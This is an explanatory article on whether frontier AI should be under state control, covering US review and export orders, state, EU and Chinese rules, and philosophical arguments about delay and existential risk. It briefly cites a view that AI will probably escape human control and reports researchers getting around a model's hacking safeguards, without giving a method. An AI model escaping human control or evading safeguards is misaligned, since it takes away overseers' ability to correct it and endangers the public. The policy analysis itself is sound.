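# Should AI development be kept under national control or left free? Stagnation weighed against catastrophic risk

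## What is the choice about?

Governments have long decided who may run a nuclear reactor or sell a new medicine. People now disagree about whether governments should have a similar say over the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). National control means a state decides who may build such AI, how they build it and when they may release it. The state can do so by law, by licence, by owning the developers or by running its own project. Free development leaves these decisions to private developers, subject only to the laws that apply to every business.

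One of the two fears behind the dispute is that the state will stall a technology that could have cured diseases and raised incomes. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, explains how this might happen. Once officials choose which firms deserve support and which uses are acceptable, it argues, review procedures crowd out experiment and a regulated monopoly eventually forms.

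The other fear is that unrestrained developers will cause a disaster. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be trusted to hold. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, go further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They think that on the present course AI will probably escape human control and that human extinction is the likely result. Yet they also reject a national project that races to build the technology, because they consider it unacceptably dangerous. So someone can fear disaster from free development and still not want the state to take over.

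### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A system at the frontier one year may be well behind it the next. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, put the number of frontier developers at roughly five. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, a newspaper column from Singapore, separates their models from the chips and data centres that run them, and from the thousands of firms that build products with them. He argues that "nationalise AI" is too blunt a proposal to assess. The argument from catastrophe concerns the frontier models and has little bearing on a delivery app with a chatbot.

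Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Much of the hope and fear about AI concerns superintelligence.

Stagnation is a lasting fall in the rate of technological progress, whereas after a delay progress resumes at its old pace. An argument that a rule would delay AI therefore does not establish that it would cause stagnation. Suppose that technology would otherwise raise incomes by 2% a year. If progress stops for five years and then resumes, incomes stay about 9% below where they would have been. If growth instead drops to 1% for good, incomes are 39% lower after fifty years and 63% lower after a hundred.

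Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the breakdown of a society. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would recover. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might kill far fewer people and still count as existential, because the loss would be permanent.

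### Degrees of control

Several arrangements lie between free development and a state monopoly, listed below roughly in order of how much they take out of private hands.

1. General law only: developers build and release what they like, and the law on fraud, negligence and crime applies to them as to anyone else, mostly after something has gone wrong.
2. Disclosure duties: developers must tell the government or the public what they are building and what their safety tests found, but they need nobody's consent.
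3. Pre-release testing: an evaluator examines each frontier model before its release.
4. Licensing: nobody may train or release a frontier model without a permit, which the state can refuse, withdraw or make conditional.
5. State shareholdings: the government acquires part of a company and gains a say in its decisions from the inside.
6. A centralised project: a single effort that the state runs or directs replaces the competing companies at the frontier.
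7. A legal ban on private development: anyone who builds frontier AI outside the state's own effort breaks the law.

Licensing differs from testing in that it lets a regulator block a model. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework under which a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. The center could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The evaluation would produce information and perhaps embarrass the developer. Advocates of licensing acknowledged its drawbacks early. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold the licences, and that regulators who depend on industry for their expertise may drift towards the industry's view.

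A "golden share" gives its owner special rights over certain company decisions, however small the stake. The R Street Institute cites the steelmaker U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used such a share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The institute worries that a government with a golden share in an AI company could use it to influence the output of the company's models.

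The order of the list is only rough, because owning a company is different from controlling it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, considers both who owns a company and what rules governments impose on it. His example is the American arms industry. The US government typically owns no part of Lockheed Martin or Boeing, but it is the main buyer of their weapons, decides which staff may see secrets, limits what they may share with foreigners, places its own employees in their plants and can require them to fill its orders first. Similarly, a government could halt work on more advanced AI until developers met its safety standards, without buying any shares. A strict licence may therefore restrict a company more than a state shareholding does.

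The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly treats the seizure of a company as the far end of a continuum. It expects any American move along it to begin with reporting, followed by conditions on training and release, and then close integration with defence and intelligence work. Outright nationalisation would come only after these had failed or a crisis had struck. On this account, the most important power is the authority to decide when a model is safe enough to release. The word "nationalisation" does not convey this, and writers use it inconsistently. The R Street Institute uses "soft" nationalisation to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing, while The Cairo Review uses it to mean a regime in which companies stay private but operate like regulated strategic infrastructure.

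At the far end of the list, a centralised project need not involve formal nationalisation, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, although the practical result may be much the same. If the state bans private development but exempts itself, the work continues in government hands, possibly faster than before.

### Control and speed

People often assume that state control means slow development and private control means fast development. All four combinations are possible.

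| | Fast development | Slow development |
|---|---|---|
| **Private control** | Companies race to build the most capable model under light regulation | Companies agree to wait, or the leader spends its lead on safety work |
| **State control** | A government takes charge of development in order to beat a rival state | A government imposes a moratorium, or several governments agree to halt |

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for the government to race to AGI with a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Barnett and Scher compare such a project with lightly regulated private development and with an international halt. They rate the danger of misuse as high under private development but low under a national project, because fewer people would have access to the technology. They rate the danger of losing control of the AI as high under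 both, and the danger of war as higher under the national project. Only under a halt do they rate the danger of losing control as low. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour a halt, but they show how national control might reduce one danger without reducing another.

Centralisation does not settle the pace of AI development either. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that presents its conclusions as very uncertain, finds effects in both directions. Pooling every company's computing power would speed the United States up, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down. China might respond by accelerating too. A larger American lead could leave room to pause later, at the most dangerous stage, but a project that politicians had sold as a race against China might be hard to stop.

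Private companies can favour waiting. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace on 12 September 2026. In theory each company could slow down whenever it liked, but Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, write that competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump stand in the way. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors.

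Waiting together raises a legal problem because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wanted the US government to waive antitrust rules so that the companies could coordinate, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Within ten days, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reported a suit that accused the four companies of unlawfully coordinating to slow AI down, possibly harming their subscribers. Companies may therefore need the state's help to hold back, even where the state owns none of them. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had already asked the US government in July to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary.

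### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever holds the power to restrain AI can err by restraining something safe (wrongful restraint) or by permitting something unsafe (wrongful permission). In the study of medicines, economists and political scientists usually call these type I and type II errors, but they disagree about which is which, so descriptive names are clearer.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a medicine before anyone can market it, is the standard example. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, set out the trade-off in a simple model. A patient has a probability *s* of surviving without a drug. The drug raises that probability by *i* through its benefits and lowers it by *r* through its side effects, so the chance of survival with it is *s* + *i* − *r*. A regulator who wants as many patients as possible to live approves the drug whenever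 *i* is greater than *r*. A regulator who counts a death the drug causes as *w* times as bad as one it would have prevented approves it only when *i* is greater than *w* times *r*. A drug that saves 15% of patients and kills 10% passes if *w* is 1, breaks even at 1.5, and is rejected at 2, even though it would save more people than it killed. Viscusi and Zeckhauser favour a *w* of 1, and think that the FDA in effect uses a higher one.

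Regulators may be too slow to approve things partly because the victims of a wrongful approval are easier to see than the victims of a delay. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, an essay by critics of the agency, gives the hypothetical case of a child who dies from a drug's side effect. Reporters interview the parents, and Congress wants to know who approved the drug. A child who dies for want of a drug still under review gets no such attention, and the parents may never learn that the drug existed. The essay quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA official whose team was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when reviews took more than two and a half years on average. His supervisor accepted the evidence but refused to sign, fearing how such a quick approval would look if anything went wrong.

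The bias can be remedied. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that the FDA roughly halved its review times between 1993 and 2003, after Congress set deadlines and let the agency charge companies fees. The errors also affect some applicants more than others. Carpenter and Ting model a regulator that knows less than the firm applying and can only approve or refuse. When testing is short, the regulator approves bad products more often from large firms, for which experiments are cheap, and the good products it refuses come mainly from small ones. Long testing reverses the pattern. If the model carries over to AI licensing, the length of the tests would affect which developers survive as well as how safe their products are.

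The two errors also differ in how easily anyone can undo them, and here the comparison with medicines starts to fail. The FDA's critics hold that wrongful permission corrects itself, because a bad drug makes people ill, doctors notice, and the maker withdraws it. Many AI failures could follow the same course, but for the worst outcomes, wrongful permission cannot be reversed. Once a powerful model has spread to private computers around the world, no recall will reach every copy, and after an extinction nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

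Wrongly restraining AI can do irreversible harm because people die while the technology is delayed, though it looks like the milder mistake because a government can later lift a ban. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that some 170,000 people die every day. He objects to the common comparison of AI development with Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette loses nothing. He compares the choice instead to that of a patient with severe heart disease, for whom both having surgery and going without it are dangerous. The strength of this comparison depends on how many of those deaths superintelligence would prevent, which nobody knows, and on whether one counts only people alive today or future generations as well.

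Restrictions on AI development can also outlast the reasons for them. Those in charge may keep postponing the end of a short moratorium until it is in effect a permanent ban. Bostrom thinks this is more likely under a government than under a company that pauses while it is ahead, since the company's pause ends when a rival catches up. He thinks it is more likely still under a strict worldwide agreement, which would leave no place where development could continue. The philosopher Toby Ord sees a moratorium's persistence as an advantage. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause implies that development resumes automatically, whereas a moratorium stays in place until society decides to end it. Indecision could therefore end a pause before society is ready, or prolong a moratorium after the danger has passed.

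## How much do governments control frontier AI now?

As of December 2026, private companies still build the leading American models, and no federal statute requires them to get a permit before release. Most of the rules they face are low on the scale from general law to state monopoly, such as requirements to publish a safety plan, report accidents and let officials run tests. But in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used a law written for exports to issue an order that led one company to withdraw two models shortly after their release. Governments therefore have more power over AI than the rules made for it give them.

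### Pre-release review in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and the order deals mainly with that danger. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for four steps.

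1. Several agencies, among them the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on falls into that class.
3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
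4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Only the first step is compulsory, and the duty falls on the agencies. The NSA needs no one's consent to assess a model it can obtain, and in that sense developers cannot opt out of its benchmarking, as Breaking Defense (2026) points out. But the order does not give the NSA power to demand a model that a company has not released.

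The review can last at most 30 days and ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. Press accounts often describe it as a 30-day wait before publication. The order doesn't name an agency to receive the model, referring only to "the Federal Government". It sets no standard that a model must pass and gives no official the power to reject one. A developer that refuses to take part faces no penalty under the order, which also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, therefore warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

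The agencies finished the detailed framework in early August, but the White House kept it private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on people briefed on the framework, reports that it covers only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves. It leaves out open models, even though developers can't recall them after release. During the review, the company limits its own employees' access to the model, stores it in a high-security environment and logs who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration share the work and encouraged companies to submit nearly final models. Axios found no clear definition of "state of the art" or of a national security risk in the framework, so a developer may have to ask whether the review applies to it.

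Under an older arrangement, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests unreleased models through separate voluntary agreements. These now include all five major American developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) puts the center's budget at $15 million a year, against the $84 million that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates it needs to carry out the president's AI plan.

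### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and shared by other companies' models.

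Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to chip companies to block sales to particular Chinese customers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, it had never before used one against every foreigner in the world. The letters are quick to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, testified that they do not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

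It is unclear whether the law allows such an order. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. It adds that a bill to bring remote access under export control was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

The department eased its controls in stages. On 26 June it let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. In its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department said Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards and releases. The department lifted the controls on both models a few days later, after Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks, the German broadcaster DW reported.

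OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it started with roughly 20 partners that officials had approved. The Next Web (2026) called this the first time a US company had launched a frontier model under an access list managed by the government. OpenAI released the model widely about two weeks later.

### Is the voluntary framework a licence?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these measures together amount to licensing. It says the president now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, all without authority from Congress. It also warns that, under secret rules, an administration could abuse the system before an election by naming its own party's national committee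 a trusted partner and leaving out the other party's.

People on the other side of politics had the same fear. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the White House called off the signing of an earlier draft in May, about three hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning, reportedly to pass on the industry's concern that voluntary review could become licensing. Sacks then defended the June version. *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, an article on the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, quotes him as saying that the review had shrunk from 90 days to 30, which let companies comply without delaying a release, and that it would apply only to models with a marked jump in hacking ability.

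The administration denies that it licenses anything, and some facts support this. The White House told reporters that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the restricted launch as "bad news" but later called the process very productive. The letter to Anthropic cannot have been a penalty for refusing the review, because the framework did not exist yet. Both delays lasted only two to three weeks.

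Kessler's testimony in July counts heavily against the denial. A congressman asked him how the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that declines the review breaks no rule, but it has been told that the bureau may restrict the release of its models.

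The United States has no licensing in the strict sense, but companies behave as though they need permission because one of them lost its two best models for over two weeks. This may be worse for a developer than a licensing system, where it could read the conditions and contest a refusal. On 9 September, 28 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they argue that rules known only to the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret on 13 October.

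The opposite complaint is that the review is too weak. A second Just Security article calls the failure to make it mandatory the order's main flaw, because developers can refuse to take part in a voluntary scheme. Both complaints can be true, since officials can put heavy pressure on a well-known company they distrust while a developer of open models stays outside the review altogether.

### Contracts, pledges and requests

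Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, it requires agencies to bring in models from several suppliers and to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify a system that troops depend on. The subject was already contentious because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February. The memorandum gives the state substantial control over the models it uses itself but doesn't affect what companies may sell to the public.

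Governments have so far come closest to owning shares in AI through hardware companies. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, but the stake gives it no authority over anyone's AI models.

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

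The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish, so the accord is a weaker form of control than a disclosure duty, which a company cannot simply drop.

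Officials also make private requests. In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments, and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their work had uncovered. Their joint statement on 5 December announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The request concerned what the companies may research, which none of the release rules cover.

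### State laws

Congress has largely left regulating frontier AI to the states, even though Trump spent the first year of his term trying to stop them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a plan for assessing and reducing their models' most serious risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise safety concerns.

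New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish frameworks, as in California, but have only 72 hours to report an incident. They can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, a small sum for companies of that size. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no state had required before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois audits resemble those in the White House accord, except that companies cannot opt out of them.

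All three laws work mainly through publicity. A developer that publishes a plan and then ignores it risks a fine and embarrassment.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Each company must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. The Act imposes heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in this class. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It must then test the model, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

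These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Enterprise DNA, a data-training company, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover; the Act applies whichever is higher. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would mainly delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, and the enforcement date for general-purpose models did not change.

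Developers do not need the European Commission's approval to release a model, but under Article 93 of the AI Act the Commission can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall one, and it can fine them if they refuse. The European regime is therefore stronger than its documentation requirements suggest. Unlike the American export order, this power comes from a published statute written for AI, and developers can challenge its use in the EU's courts.

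### China

China requires clearance before a company launches a public AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes any widely available chatbot. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, the company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and for at least 90% of a sample of the answers to be acceptable.

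This is licensing in the strict sense, but the assessment deals largely with political content, discrimination and privacy, and much less with the catastrophic risks that lead Western writers to propose licences. The rules also exempt research and services that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer can therefore face a much stricter test before opening a chatbot at home than before publishing a model for foreigners to download.

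The Chinese state also exerts control over people and deals. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear they might reveal secrets. In January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce began examining whether the American company Meta had complied with Chinese rules on exports and foreign investment when it bought Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore. Such measures can keep talent and technology in the country without state ownership.

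### Which measures can stop a release?

| Measure | Place on the scale | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 | Pre-release testing, voluntary | None |
| US export controls | Licensing, imposed on one company at a time | Yes, on disputed legal grounds |
| US defence memorandum | Conditions on the state's own purchases | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledges | None |
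| California, New York and Illinois laws | Disclosure duties, with audits in Illinois from 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act | Disclosure duties and compulsory risk management | Yes, once the model is on the market |
| China's generative AI rules | Licensing of public services | Yes, before launch |

The Chinese and European powers depend on a company offering its model to others. A developer that trains a very capable model and uses it only for its own research largely escapes both. The American export order went further in this one respect by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from models the company had built.

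## What is lost when technological progress is delayed?

A government that holds back an AI model may prevent harm, but it also holds back whatever good the model would have done. The size of that loss depends partly on practical matters, such as how quickly better AI leads to better medicine. It also depends on whether we should count people who might live in the distant future. If we should, almost any delay to progress means losing an astronomical number of potential lives, and extinction would mean losing vastly more.

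### Bostrom's argument

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost when the settlement of space is delayed. Stars radiate energy into empty space, and an advanced civilisation could use it to support people. Bostrom puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, at about 10¹³, and supposes that ten billion people could live around each, which makes room for 10²³ people at a time. If each of them lived for about a century, every century of delay in settling those stars would mean 10²³ fewer lives, or over ten trillion fewer for each second of delay. This is his most conservative estimate. If computers could run human minds, he thinks the loss would be about 10³⁸ lives a century.

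The moral premises are that most of these lives would be worth living, that creating such lives is good, that their value adds up, and that a life a million years from now matters as much as one today. Anyone who accepts all this seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry, because bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity.

Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety should come first, because a delay loses only the first part of a future that extinction would eliminate entirely. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk at the start. He therefore estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile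 if it lowers the risk by more than one in a hundred million.

That ratio depends heavily on how much weight distant centuries get. Bostrom says that his conclusion survives some discounting, but it would not survive much. At a discount rate of 1% a year, each year of delay loses about 1% of the future's value, so one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of about one year. The argument also supports delay only if someone uses the extra time to make the technology safer. Otherwise, the delay loses lives without reducing the risk.

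### Whose lives count?

Bostrom's calculations rest on the impersonal view, which counts the lives of people who might come to exist as well as the lives of those who will exist anyway. Many people find this odd, since someone who never exists can't miss anything. The philosopher William MacAskill defended the view in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He asks us to imagine a ten-year life filled with extreme suffering. Almost everyone agrees that creating it would be wrong because of the suffering itself. But if we have a reason not to create a terrible life, he sees no good ground for denying that we have a reason to create a wonderful one.

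Thornley, in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, describes people who hold a person-affecting view as believing that, other things being equal, we may create happy people but do not have to. On this view, extinction is terrible for those it kills, but the absence of later generations is no further loss.

Bostrom estimates that if nobody now alive will live to see the stars settled, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. He places this loss in the same range as those from poverty and disease, so reducing existential risk would be very important without outweighing everything else. But he also thinks it overconfident to give less than about a 1% chance that some people now alive will benefit from settlement, because medicine might learn to halt ageing. Those people could then gain enormously long and good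 lives, provided that humanity survives and the technology arrives before they die, so both safety and speed matter.

A rough calculation shows how far the two views differ. About 170,000 people die each day, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population each year. Suppose a future technology would prevent nearly all of these deaths. On a person-affecting view, delaying it by a year would be worthwhile only if the delay cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, while on the impersonal view a reduction of a billionth would be enough. If the technology would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the person-affecting threshold would fall to about 0.075 percentage points. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence works through this trade-off in detail.

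### When does earlier progress leave people better off?

Bostrom's estimate of the loss from delay assumes that the future ends at a time we cannot change, when the stars burn out. Toby Ord questions that kind of assumption in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by Forethought. He imagines a burst of progress that puts all of civilisation a year ahead in technology, institutions and morals. Economists usually count this as a lasting benefit, because life is getting better and each later year would be better than it would otherwise have been. Ord points out that they tend to leave out the eventual end of civilisation.

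Suppose a world lasts four years, with a quality of life of 1, 2, 3 and then 4, for a total of 10. Now suppose progress comes a year earlier. If an asteroid ends this world on a fixed date, people live through years of quality 2, 3, 4 and 5, a total of 14, because they lose the worst year and gain a better one at the end. If the world instead ends because its people invent a weapon that destroys them, the weapon also comes a year earlier. They lose the first year without gaining another at the end, so they get 2, 3 and 4, a total of 9.

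The same holds for a future of any length. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord treats the value of the future as the area under a curve of how well things are going at each moment. Advancing progress shifts the curve to the left, so everything happens earlier. If the end also comes earlier by the same amount, the area shrinks by exactly the slice skipped at the start.

Ord treats asteroids, supervolcanoes and the death of the sun as ends to humanity whose timing does not depend on progress. He thinks progress may bring other ends closer, such as nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow build-up of bureaucracy. He does not guess which kind is more likely, and he allows that the truth may lie in between. He finds the reply that progress could protect us from natural disasters weak, because the natural risk of extinction is already small and progress seems to have added larger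 risks.

He also limits his conclusion to comparing progress now with the same progress a little later, and says that it doesn't undermine the case for progress over stasis. But it does weaken a common argument against slowing AI. To show that a year's delay does lasting harm to humanity as a whole, one needs a view about how humanity's history will end, as well as evidence that progress has been good so far. People who die during that year lose their share of the benefits however that history ends, which is why the person-affecting view gives speed more weight.

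A government cannot advance everything together. Real policies speed up some things and leave others alone, which Ord calls differential progress. He notes an awkward consequence for enthusiasts of progress: if advancing everything would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts must be worse than it looked.

### Delay and permanent stagnation

In 2013 Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes. One is extinction. Another is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that are physically achievable. In the other two, humanity reaches maturity in a deeply flawed form, or reaches it and later ruins itself. Permanent stagnation is on the list because it forfeits nearly all of the future that extinction does.

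This is a much stronger condition than ordinary stagnation. If growth halved permanently, people would still reach any given level of wealth, but it would take about twice as long. By Bostrom's 2003 reasoning, getting there in two thousand years instead of one thousand loses very little of a future that lasts a billion years. So someone who takes the impersonal view has little reason to fear a slowdown in itself, unless slow progress makes it more likely that humanity never gets there.

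MacAskill thinks technological stagnation could itself be dangerous. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he imagines technological progress stopping permanently in the 1920s. Without a good substitute for coal and oil, people would have had to keep burning them until supplies ran out or the climate broke down. He fears that we could stagnate at a similarly unsustainable level, able to engineer a pandemic but not yet able to defend against one. He also expects a stagnant society to become less free. Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022) quotes him as predicting that values favouring "hierarchy and conformity" would spread once science and critical thinking were no longer rewarded.

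MacAskill expects progress to slow as birth rates fall and the supply of researchers dwindles, and AI that can do research would make up the shortage. A long halt to AI might therefore do more to cause stagnation than a long halt to any other technology. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, an essay for readers who share MacAskill's concern for the far future, argues on similar grounds that a moratorium carries its own risk. The world's population will not collapse during a five-year pause, so the worry applies mainly to pauses that never end, which Bostrom thinks are a real possibility. MacAskill later changed his emphasis, telling 80,000 Hours in another interview that he now works mostly on preparing for human-level AI and the extremely rapid technological change it might bring.

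### Growth and the chance of survival

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives a mathematical form to the claim that standing still is dangerous. It starts from the hazard rate, the chance per year that humanity destroys itself. In its simplest model, this rate, δ(*A*), depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk, *X*, and the probability that humanity never destroys itself is exp(−*X*).

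Because technology passes through each level once, they can add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) ÷ (speed of progress at *A*) d*A*

The faster civilisation passes through a stage of technology, the less total risk it runs there. If a stage carries a risk of 0.2% a year and lasts 50 years, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving it. At double the speed, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance rises to about 95%. If progress stops, the risk continues indefinitely. Even at 0.1% a year, the chance of survival falls to 37% after a thousand years and below 1% after five thousand.

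Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that technology would otherwise keep advancing without limit, that some risk always remains, and that acceleration speeds up every technology equally, including both defences and weapons. Under these assumptions, acceleration improves the odds of survival if the hazard is on course to fall towards zero fast enough. If it isn't, catastrophe is certain in the long run, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that.

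Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model offers a reason why the hazard might eventually fall, which is that people buy more safety as they get richer. In the model, a planner divides what the economy could produce between consumption and safety. When people are poor, extra consumption is very valuable to them, so the planner accepts the risks of new technology. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less and a catastrophe would destroy a more valuable future, so the planner spends heavily on safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, as pollution has in some industrial countries, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Survival is possible in this model only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough. The exponent γ measures that decline in the standard formula for utility, and it must be greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a common estimate.

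In one illustration of the model, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and begins to fall in about 25 years, which gives humanity roughly a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden leap of ten years in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year halt at today's level of technology, followed by normal growth, would add 0.01 to the cumulative hazard and lower the chance of survival from 65% to a little over 64%. These figures are illustrative, and the true hazard may be quite different. They still show that a delay is far less harmful than permanent stagnation, which takes the chance of survival to zero. A decade's pause lowers it by less than one percentage point, a loss that safer AI could easily offset.

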